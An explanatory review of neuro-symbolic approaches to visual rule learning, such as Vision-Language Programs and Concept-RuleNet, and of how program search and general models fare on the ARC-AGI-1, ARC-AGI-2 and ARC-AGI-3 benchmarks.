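The weight of a program is the product of the weights of its parts, and all functions have the same weight. In their 2025 preprint, Wüst and colleagues turned the words' weights into probabilities by scaling them to add up to 1 within each type. They dropped the scaling in the 2026 version because it lowered the weights of words in types with many words. This choice has little effect on scores. Using the formula instead of giving every word the same weight changed the average scores of the five VLMs they tested by between −0.9 and +1.1 points.

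The search ranks programs by accuracy, the share of example images they classify correctly, and breaks ties by weight. Ties are common because twelve images allow only thirteen different accuracies. No word weighs more than 1, so adding a word never raises a program's weight, and the search usually picks the shorter of two programs that fit equally well. Testing a program takes only a few look-ups because the VLM has already described every image, so ten seconds are enough for the search.

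With so few examples, some programs fit by chance. A program whose answers were random would match all twelve labels once in 2¹² = 4,096 cases, so out of 100,000 such programs about 24 would fit perfectly. With twenty examples, the expected number is 0.1. Real programs don't answer at random, but the calculation helps explain why, in the supplement to *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, VLP does well with very short searches but tends to overfit, choosing accidental rules, when the search runs longer.

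### The round objects

One puzzle has positive photographs of donuts, coins, clocks and wheels, and negative ones of money cases, croissants and notebooks. The rule is "round objects". When Wüst and colleagues prompted the VLM Qwen3-VL directly, its proposed rule was abundance, such as many instances of the same object. It then classified both test images as positive, although one was negative.

Inside VLP, the same model only has to name things and describe one photograph at a time. The lists below are invented, for four of the twelve images:

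| Image | Label | List from `get_objects` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | [[donut, round], [plate, white]] |
| 2 | positive | coin, round, metallic |
| 3 | negative | croissant, brown |
| 4 | negative | notebook, rectangular |

A program that looks for a coin gets three of the four right, because it misses the donut. One that accepts anything without a rectangular object also gets three right, because it lets in the croissant. Only a program that looks for the property "round" gets all four, and this is the one VLP found:

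```
(exists_property (get_objects IMG) round)
```

It classified both test images correctly. Qwen3-VL could evidently already recognise round things, but it lacked a way to check its proposed rule against every example.

### Results on five tests

The researchers used four sets of photographs and one set of rendered scenes.

| Test | Images | Example of a rule | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-HOI | people doing things with objects | carrying a surfboard | 166 |
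| Bongard-OpenWorld | varied photographs | a lighthouse by the sea | 200 |
| Bongard-RWR | photographs that express Bongard's original ideas | round objects | 60 |
| COCOLogic | everyday photographs | a dog or a car, but not both | 10 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-like scenes | a small metal cube and a small metal sphere | 3 |

The three Bongard tests give twelve examples per problem and the other two give twenty. The score is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on positives and negatives, so guessing scores 50. Each cell gives the score of a VLM that states and applies a rule by itself, then the score of the same VLM inside VLP, averaged over three runs.

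| VLM | Average | Bongard-HOI | Bongard-OpenWorld | Bongard-RWR | COCOLogic | CLEVR-Hans3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 57.4 → 70.9 | 60.5 → 77.7 | 59.2 → 67.5 | 47.2 → 53.9 | 71.5 → 81.0 | 48.3 → 74.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 61.5 → 68.3 | 66.9 → 74.3 | 62.5 → 64.7 | 51.4 → 52.8 | 78.4 → 76.7 | 48.3 → 73.3 |
| Kimi-VL | 58.5 → 65.5 | 59.8 → 69.4 | 58.6 → 59.4 | 46.4 → 52.5 | 77.9 → 70.1 | 50.0 → 76.1 |
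| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.1 → 69.5 | 65.2 → 68.8 | 66.2 → 62.9 | 49.7 → 49.2 | 73.2 → 80.5 | 46.1 → 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.4 → 68.9 | 69.0 → 74.5 | 68.5 → 66.3 | 55.8 → 58.3 | 73.9 → 79.1 | 50.0 → 66.1 |

Every model gained accuracy on average, but both Qwen models lost accuracy on Bongard-OpenWorld, and InternVL3-14B and Kimi-VL lost accuracy on COCOLogic. Much of the average gain comes from CLEVR-Hans3, which has only three rules and 60 test images but counts as much in the average as Bongard-HOI, which has 166 problems. Without CLEVR-Hans3, InternVL3-8B still gains 10.4 points, while the other four models gain only about 2 or 3.

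CLEVR-Hans3 also suits the DSL unusually well. One of the functions takes an object and two properties, so "a small metal cube and a small metal sphere" is two calls joined by `and`. The VLMs alone had no such template, and all of them scored at or just below chance. Wüst and colleagues suggest that the rendered scenes were unfamiliar to the models and that structured reasoning helps more when perception is uncertain. The close match between the DSL and the dataset's rules seems at least as likely an explanation.

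They also conclude that a VLM's size has little effect on VLP, since the smaller InternVL3 model scored best. But that ranking changed when the VLMs always chose their most probable next word instead of sampling. InternVL3-8B fell from 70.9 to 67.3, and Qwen3-VL rose from 68.9 to 71.4.

### Lists without a search

VLP turns images into lists and uses a search to find the rule. To separate the effects of these two changes, Wüst and colleagues gave the VLMs the same lists instead of the images and had them state a rule and apply it. The table shows averages over the five tests.

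| VLM | Images, VLM finds the rule | Lists, VLM finds the rule | Lists, search finds the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 57.4 | 56.6 | 70.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 61.5 | 61.5 | 68.3 |
| Kimi-VL | 58.5 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.1 | 56.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.4 | 56.0 | 68.9 |

The lists alone helped none of the models on average, so the improvement came from the symbolic part of the system. The lists must have contained enough information to find better rules, since the search found them there. But the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of finding a rule from the benefit of applying it, because the program also applied its rule exactly to the test images, while the VLMs judged each test list themselves. Qwen3-VL's middle figure comes from a single run in which the model failed to finish its answer in over 60 per cent of cases.

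A different prompt might also have helped, as it did for GPT-4 on Raven's matrices. In the control, these fairly small VLMs couldn't use the lists in this format, but stronger models might be able to.

### Programs against thinking models

The obvious alternative to a search is a model that reasons at length before it answers. Wüst and colleagues compared these "thinking" models with non-thinking versions inside VLP, in one run each. They also tried GPT-5 inside VLP with low reasoning effort.

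| System | COCOLogic | Tokens | CLEVR-Hans3 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL, thinking | 52.2 | 106,446 | 30.0 | 46,941 |
| Kimi-VL in VLP | 68.3 | 43,958 | 83.3 | 6,584 |
| Qwen3-VL, thinking | 81.8 | 108,346 | 46.7 | 106,922 |
| Qwen3-VL in VLP | 78.8 | 22,341 | 68.3 | 5,052 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 78.5 | 115,813 | 65.0 | 98,046 |
| GPT-5 in VLP, no reasoning | 81.8 | 17,404 | 68.3 | 8,058 |
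| GPT-5 in VLP, low reasoning | 84.3 | 183,387 | 70.0 | 84,642 |

For GPT-5, the programs matched or slightly beat long reasoning with about a seventh of the tokens on COCOLogic and a twelfth on CLEVR-Hans3. The lead in accuracy is uncertain, because the difference between 65.0 and 68.3 per cent on CLEVR-Hans3 is only two of the 60 test images. Scores from a single run can be off by more than that. Kimi-VL scored 83.3 per cent here but averaged 76.1 over three runs. Its 30.0 per cent when thinking is far below chance, so it probably failed to give usable answers in many cases.

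Running times follow a similar pattern. GPT-5 took 3,208 seconds on CLEVR-Hans3 when reasoning on its own and 262 seconds inside VLP. The one exception is Kimi-VL on COCOLogic, which took 4,604 seconds inside VLP and 3,787 on its own. The search takes ten seconds per task, and VLP spends nearly all the remaining time having the VLM describe every image. Answering directly without long reasoning is still by far the fastest, at 6 to 21 seconds per task.

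Wüst and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. More capable models would probably find more of these rules by themselves, but judging by the low-reasoning result, a strong model may also benefit from the search.

### From 20 examples to 100

More examples should rule out rules that fit only by chance. Wüst and colleagues raised the number from 20 to 100 on the problems that had enough images (67 in Bongard-HOI and 8 in COCOLogic). Accuracy improved for the VLMs inside VLP, but stagnated or fell for the same VLMs working alone. The researchers suggest that a VLM given all the images at once pays less attention to each. VLP describes each image separately, so 100 images take longer to process but don't reduce the attention each one gets.

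The surfboard problem from Bongard-HOI shows how the programs change. The positives show people carrying surfboards, and the negatives show people surfing or standing near their boards. With 12 or 20 examples, InternVL3-14B's program was

```
(exists_action (get_actions IMG) holding)
```

which fits every example but would also accept somebody holding an umbrella. With 100 examples, the program required either "holding" or "standing" together with a surfboard. That names the right object. But people who stand near their surfboards are among the negatives, so the program works only if the VLM uses "standing" in some narrower way. The smaller InternVL3-8B arrived at walking with or holding a surfboard, which is closer to what a person would say.

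### Repairing a rule by editing the language

Because VLP's rule is a short program over named words, a user can see what it relies on. On CLEVR-Hans3, Wüst and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL's programs sometimes used the colours red and gold, which had nothing to do with the true rule. For the class with a small metal cube and sphere, one such program accepted an image if it either contained a red object or contained no gold metallic cylinder, but not both. This rule fitted all but one of the examples. Such a shortcut differs from those Marconato and colleagues study, because the words may be accurate and only the rule is wrong.

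The researchers deleted "red" and "gold" from the vocabulary and ran the search again, which improved Qwen3-VL's performance by 13.3 per cent. This fix required no training, whereas NS-VQA needed a new shape recogniser to stop it confusing shape with colour.

InternVL3 had a different problem. Its list of properties included "small" and "large", but its image descriptions often left them out, perhaps because size depends on the other objects in the scene. The search can't use a word that is missing from the descriptions. Adding functions that query the VLM directly, for example about whether the image contains a cube that is small compared with the other objects, brought InternVL3 to 96 per cent. NeSyCoCo had trouble with size for much the same reason.

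Both repairs depended on someone who knew what the rule ought to look like. A user who doesn't know the rule has to judge from the images whether red is a coincidence, and in another task a colour may be the whole rule. The researchers also measured the improvement on the same three problems where they had found the faults, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much the repairs would help on new problems.

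### What the programs can't say, and what misleads them

VLP can only use words that the VLM proposed at the start. Wüst and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how often the VLM's lists contained the words that the correct rule needs. They did so least often on Bongard-RWR, for objects, properties and actions alike. VLP also scored lowest on this test, between 49.2 and 58.3 per cent, so it mostly failed to capture the abstract ideas behind Bongard's drawings.

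The prompt for `get_objects` may also cause the VLM to omit some objects. In one of its worked examples, a table and a cup are visible and both words are on the list, but the correct output is empty because neither object has a listed property. A VLM that follows this example would leave out a cake with no listed property, and a program that looks for a cake would then answer no.

Some models also produced malformed lists. Kimi-VL sometimes repeated the same items without ever closing the list, and about 13 per cent of its descriptions on COCOLogic were unreadable. The system repairs such lists automatically, but the repaired lists often contain invented objects or less information, which probably explains part of Kimi-VL's loss on that test.

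A description can mark an object as "leftmost" or "centered", but it doesn't record where one object is relative to another, and the language has no variables for referring to a particular object. The rule "there is a red cube left of a sphere", the deductive example in the first section, therefore has no exact program in VLP. The researchers tested an extension on two of Bongard's original problems whose rule is a triangle above a circle. InternVL3-8B had solved neither, with or without VLP. They showed GPT-5 the DSL and ten images from one problem and asked it for five new functions. These included `above`, `below` and `left_of`, and with them VLP solved both problems. Each new function queries the VLM about whether the relation holds, so its accuracy depends on how well the VLM recognizes that relation. Two problems are also too few to show how often such an extension works.

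Langenfeld and colleagues avoid this limit by letting Claude write ordinary Python that measures the drawings. When they supplied the correct rule, programs alone classified 79.2 per cent of drawings correctly in the spatial problems, against 74.4 per cent for Claude's verbal judgement. In problems about number, programs scored 75.6 per cent and verbal judgement 87.8, because each drawing has to be divided into parts in its own way before the parts can be counted. Their combined system, which falls back on verbal judgement when no program fits well, scored 86.5 per cent over all the problems, three points more than verbal judgement alone. VLP has no such fallback and returns its best program even when that program fits poorly.

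A fallback might have helped on Bongard-OpenWorld, where the correct rule can be a concept such as "aerial view", which is not an object, property or action. Wüst and colleagues attribute the losses there to wrong labels. In the problem "wooden floor living room", two of the six positive examples show a dining area and a staircase. A program for the true rule would get at most ten of the twelve examples right, so any program that fits eleven replaces it, regardless of its rule. A VLM used directly tends to produce a loose rule that tolerates such exceptions.

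The explanation is plausible, but it covers only the errors in the examples. Some of the mistakes the researchers describe are in the test images, and those hurt every method equally. In a problem about pink ribbons, for instance, both test images show white ones. The researchers also don't report how many labels are wrong, and the two InternVL3 models improved on the same data.

### Concept-RuleNet: words drawn from labelled images

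*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the vocabulary problem in ordinary classification, where each image belongs to a named class such as a type of blood cell. An earlier system, Symbol-LLM, has a language model generate the words for each class from its name alone. For the basophil, a white blood cell involved in allergies, this produced phrases such as "presence of an allergic stimulus", which an image of a cell cannot show.

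In Concept-RuleNet, a VLM first describes some labelled training images. GPT-4o-mini then proposes phrases based on both the class name and these descriptions, joins up to three of them with "and" to form each rule, and rates how well the rule follows from the descriptions. The method keeps only rules rated above 0.7. For the basophil, the remaining rules mention dark-stained nuclei and granules, which are visible under a microscope.

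To classify an image, a VLM scores each phrase by comparing its logits for "yes" and "no", as NePTune does. A rule's score is that of its weakest phrase, and a class's score is that of its best rule. The system then blends this with the VLM's own prediction:

final score = (1 − λ) × VLM's score + λ × rule score

In one example, the VLM gives a basophil 0.48 and a rival cell type 0.52, so by itself it would choose the wrong cell type. The basophil rules score 0.95. With λ = 0.5, the basophil's final score is 0.715.

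The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each figure is the mean for three VLMs, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6.

| Test | VLM alone | With Symbol-LLM | With Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | 11.1 | 11.1 | 17.3 |
| Skin conditions (DermaMNIST) | 17.1 | 24.5 | 35.0 |
| Land use from satellites (UC Merced) | 48.4 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| Land use from satellites (WHU) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 22.7 |
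| Species (iNaturalist) | 57.2 | 58.1 | 59.0 |

Using words drawn from images instead of class names raised accuracy by about five points on average. On UC Merced with InstructBLIP, accuracy rose from 48.00 to 57.33 per cent as the researchers added the image descriptions to successive stages of the process, and the largest gain came when GPT-4o-mini used them to look for new phrases. Absolute scores were still low on BloodMNIST, which has eight types of cell. The VLMs did no better than guessing there, and 17.3 per cent is too low to be useful in a laboratory.

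The score also depends on how the rules and the VLM are blended. The same system scored 57.33 with λ = 0.7 but 48.00 with λ = 0.9, where the rules decide almost alone. The rules and the VLM evidently make different mistakes, and neither is reliable enough to use alone. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues report that a medical VLM, LLaVA-Med, improves the scoring of phrases on both medical tests. But in their own figures, accuracy rose in only one of six comparisons (skin conditions with LLaVA-1.6, from 48.74 to 66.33) and fell in the other five.

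In Concept-RuleNet, GPT-4o-mini keeps a rule because it sounds right for the class, and no step counts how many training images the rule classifies correctly. VLP selects rules by that count but doesn't check whether they are sensible, which is how a red object and a gold cylinder could end up in a rule about small metal shapes. Each method could add the other's check.

### Training a model to find the rules

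A model can also learn to find rules itself. Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *RuleForge*, generated 108,797 Bongard-style problems from 62 basic rules, such as "more outlined than filled objects". They trained VLMs to choose the correct rule from a list and explain it. In later stages, the models also learned to write programs that draw new scenes according to a given rule, and were rewarded when the scenes passed an exact checker.

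Their main model, UniLIP, improved its accuracy at choosing the rule from 64.08 to 85.01 per cent on familiar rules, and from 37.58 to 66.00 per cent on combinations of two familiar rules that never occurred together in training. The share of its drawn scenes that obeyed the rule rose from 2.91 to 70.99 per cent on familiar rules and reached 38.40 per cent on new combinations.

So training helps with new combinations, although these remain much harder. But the model chose from a list that contained the correct rule, whereas VLP has to come up with the rule. The drawing test supplied the rule in words, so it doesn't show that the model can turn a rule it has inferred into a working program. The problems are also all computer-drawn and follow rules that people wrote down, while a user's photographs may follow a rule that isn't on the list.

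## ARC-AGI: abstract puzzles and the advance of general models

Vision-Language Programs had to describe photographs in words before it could search for a rule. ARC-AGI puzzles require little of that work because they are small grids of coloured squares, usually given to a model as rows of digits, with one digit per colour. The model doesn't have to recognise colours in an image, so the puzzles mostly test whether it can find the rule.

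François Chollet published the first collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after the same hidden change. The solver must work out the change and produce the whole output grid for a new input. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. Its makers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people with no training solved each puzzle.

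ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, also accepts models that can't process images. These models still need some perception, since they must notice that certain digits form a frame or a ship.

### One puzzle, two routes to the answer

This invented puzzle is much smaller than a real one. The digit 0 is an empty square.

```
Example 1         Example 2         Example 3         Test
0 3 0    0 0 0    5 0 5    0 0 0    0 0 0    0 0 0    2 0 0    ? ? ?
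0 0 0 →  0 0 0    0 0 0 →  0 0 0    6 0 0 →  0 0 0    8 0 7 →  ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 3 0    0 0 0    5 0 5    0 0 0    6 0 0    0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

One route is program search. The system generates candidate programs, runs each on the example inputs, and keeps those that reproduce every output exactly.

| Candidate program | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Answer to the test (rows from top to bottom) |
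|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the grid upside down | fits | fits | fails | – |
| Move each column's lowest colour to the bottom and delete the rest | fits | fits | fits | 000, 000, 807 |
| Let all colours fall and stack up | fits | fits | fits | 000, 200, 807 |

In Python, the last candidate is:

```
def fall(grid):
    columns = []
    for column in zip(*grid):
        colours = [c for c in column if c != 0]
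        empty = [0] * (len(column) - len(colours))
        columns.append(empty + colours)
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*columns)]
```

The other route is to answer directly. The model receives the same digits and writes the nine digits of the answer, perhaps after reasoning in words. Because no interpreter applies the rule, the model may have the right rule and still drop the 2 while writing out the grid. But it doesn't have to turn a loose idea such as "complete the pattern" into code. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, cites research in which the two routes succeeded on different kinds of puzzle and combining them came close to human performance on ARC-AGI-1.

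### What the examples can and can't rule out

Checking candidates on the examples guards against wrong programs, such as the upside-down one, which fits only two of the three examples. This check is far stricter than the one in Vision-Language Programs, where each example image is labeled only yes or no. Nine squares with ten possible values each allow a billion different grids, so hardly any program reproduces even one output by luck.

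Some programs pass the check by reproducing every example but give wrong outputs for other grids. No example in the invented puzzle has two colours in one column, so the examples fit both a program that deletes the upper colour and one that stacks it. ARC-AGI allows two attempts at each test grid, so a solver could submit both answers. A program could even pass the check by storing the three example outputs and returning the one that belongs to the input, but it would be useless on the test.

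Many systems therefore prefer short programs, which are too short to store the answers. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses the examples, weighing each program's errors against its complexity.

People, too, sometimes choose a short rule that is wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes a search for programs that produce the wrong answers people gave to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Those programs were often shorter than the program for the true rule. In one puzzle, the solver must copy the contents of a frame after turning or reflecting them to match coloured squares scattered around it. Someone who overlooks the scattered squares might copy the contents unchanged.

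For some puzzles, the search finds no correct answer for a check to pick out. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle that Land describes, the shapes resemble spaceships with coloured particles inside, on the exhaust side. The rule is to take the particles out and line them up at the nose, in the direction of travel. Land's solver produced 29 candidate answers, and all were wrong.

When several candidates remain, the system has to choose among them. Land argues that taking the most common answer works badly on hard puzzles, because often only a few attempts find the right idea. Land's solver instead gives all the candidates' reasoning to a judge model, which compares them side by side. On the public puzzles, this solved seven more test grids than a majority vote.

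### From hand-made languages to general models

The best entries in the first public competition, in 2020, tried chains of grid operations from a hand-made DSL, kept those that fitted the examples and applied them to the test input. A DSL with 100 operations has 100 million chains of four, and the search cannot use an operation that the designers left out. Progress was slow, and the record on ARC-AGI-1 was still 33 per cent in 2024, before that year's competition raised it to 55.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2024).

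AlexNot, which uses search without a neural network, scored 13.33 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard.

Language models removed the need to design a DSL because they could write Python. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists several systems of this kind. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write a large number of programs per puzzle. Jeremy Berman's system improved its programs over several rounds, and Eric Pang's used the approach of DreamCoder, an earlier system that builds up a library of reusable program parts. Berman later replaced Python with English instructions for a language model to carry out, and scored slightly higher than Pang had with code.

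*ARC Prize 2025* uses the term refinement loop for systems that keep revising a solution to one puzzle in response to feedback. In early December 2025 the company Poetiq's loop, built around Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, well ahead of every model that answered directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro matched it later that month without a loop. But Land found that repeated revision made the candidate solutions more alike and lowered the score, so the 29 candidates in Land's system come from independent attempts that work with text, images or code.

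Small networks can also answer directly. The Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters, improves its answer grid over repeated passes, and Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles themselves. Both did fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 but solved few ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The large general models then overtook every other approach:

| Date | System | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
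|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Greenblatt, GPT-4o | many Python programs | 50 | – |
| 2024 | Berman | Python programs, improved in rounds | 53.6 | – |
| 2025 | Pang | Python programs and a library | 77.1 | 26.0 |
| 2025 | Berman, Grok-4 | English instructions, improved in rounds | 79.6 | 29.4 |
| 2025 | Tiny Recursive Model | direct answer | 45 | 8 |
| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | direct answer | – | 37.6 |
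| Dec 2025 | Poetiq, Gemini 3 Pro | refinement loop | – | 54 |
| Early 2026 | Land | 29 candidates and a judge | 94.5 | 72.9 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | direct answer | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | direct answer | 98.5 | 95.8 |

The last two rows come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The table mixes public and non-public puzzles, so small differences mean little, but the trend is clear. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8 per cent under ARC Prize's testing policy, in which a model receives the puzzle and returns the answer grid without code execution or other tools.

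Program writing remains common in the annual competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from a winning score of 24.03 a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model. In that entry, several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so it is unclear how much of the score came from the programs.

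### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced small turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a frame, tries an action and sees the next frame, and from this has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 provide examples, but here the player has to produce them by acting. Every action counts against the score, which compares the number of actions with a human baseline, the median among people who completed the level.

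People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

When the test appeared in March 2026, every frontier model scored under 1 per cent, as The Decoder reported. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 per cent in early July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 two weeks later. In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for one model, 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 on an adapted one. Later models also do worse on the standard setup:

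| Model | Standard setup | Best listed run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.95 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8 | 97.46 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2 | 97.72 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3 | 100 |

The best runs of the OpenAI and Google models used the adapted setup, and Fable 5.2's best run presumably did too. On the standard setup, Fable 5.2 leads by almost eleven points, and the gap between its two scores is the smallest in the table.

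### What the adapted setup added

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction.

OpenAI had tested both features, retained reasoning and compaction, in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup then discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to reinterpret the game each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both features on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gave the model no tools in either condition.

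ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Each row is a level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depends heavily on reasoning effort in the standard setup, although "none" beats "low", but hardly changes with effort in the adapted setup. With reasoning set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting probably comes from keeping a better record of the game.

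ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing companies' models because it gives every model the same interface. It also holds that a future general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. OpenAI argues for the other setup because people use its models with these features on. The human baseline partly supports OpenAI's position, since the people who set it could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier.

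### Did the winning runs write programs?

They did not in the ordinary sense. ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default and declares any tool it allows. For the adapted setup, it lists only memory features. But Astra did write symbols in its notes. For one game, these included "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to mechanisms it had named by colour. Other notes matched each control with its coordinates or recorded the player's position, direction and load. ARC Prize describes this as shorthand rather than a full programming language.

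When ARC Prize tested Astra separately in a setup called PRO-LONG, which provides a sandbox for running code, the model wrote a lot of code. For a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what the game showed, much as a candidate program for a puzzle is checked by running it on the example grids.

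Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether such programs help by having four versions of a coding agent play the 25 public games. The first had to keep a written description of the game's rules. The second also had to maintain a working simulation in code, and the third had to simplify that code regularly as well. The fourth also had to replay its past actions through the simulation and match every recorded frame exactly. All four could run Python at any time, so the study compared ways of using code, with no code-free baseline.

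The version with exact replay scored highest at every setting, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. Requiring a simulation without that check did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5, agents that kept their rules in words did better than those with an unchecked simulation. Rodionov also notes that a simulation matching every recorded frame may still be wrong about situations the agent has not met, so the check has the same limitation as it does for grid puzzles.

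Rodionov's later runs with GPT-5.6 Sol can be roughly compared with OpenAI's because both used the public games. Without tools, the model scored 13.3 per cent on the official setup and 38.3 per cent with better memory. As a coding agent with exact replay, it completed every level and scored about 99 per cent. The agent also had persistent files and different prompts, so the gain can't be attributed to code alone. Still, better memory by itself was far from enough for this model, though it was enough for GPT-6 Astra, which is two months newer.

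Agents built on smaller models still rely on code. Frieder's agent scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. It tests ideas about the rules in short sequences of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. Faisal reports that the winning entry in the competition's paper track lets a model use code to search a full record of what it saw and did.

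### Two readings of the same scores

These results can support the view that general models have made symbolic modules unnecessary. ARC Prize's official runs used no DSL, program search or executor. GPT-6.2 Astra answers ARC-AGI-2 puzzles directly and scores about 80 points higher than AlexNot, though the two were tested on different sets of puzzles. By July 2026, Poetiq's loop and Land's solver were both scoring below models working alone.

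Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for neuro-symbolic AI, drew the opposite conclusion. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it vindicating that an OpenAI model builds and works with symbolic models of its surroundings. He sees the key open question as how robust this ability is.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Astra's notes are symbolic in that they name objects and operations in a form a person can read. But the network carries out each step itself, without a separate executor, and the next frame of the game shows whether the step worked. A neuro-symbolic system such as NS-CL or ViperGPT has an executor that always applies an operation in the same way. The official runs are evidence against needing that executor for these puzzles, but not against symbols as such. They also can't show whether the model invents rules and tests them one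 by one in its hidden reasoning, because ARC Prize doesn't see that reasoning.

The claim that the models succeed by writing and testing programs fits Frieder's agents and GPT-5.6 Sol in Rodionov's study, but it doesn't fit the 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 or the 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 unless "program" includes notes that only the model itself can carry out. Running one of the strongest models with and without code, with the same memory and on games that are new to it, would settle how much an interpreter adds for such models, but nobody appears to have published that experiment.

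Training may also explain part of the rise. *ARC Prize 2025* warns that a model can overfit to a type of puzzle, doing well on new puzzles because its training covered that type so thoroughly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5, which also translated games into algebra, made smaller gains on a private set of other puzzles. ARC Prize does not treat Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have deterministic rules and a definite goal, so a rule the model has worked out correctly stays correct for the rest of the game.
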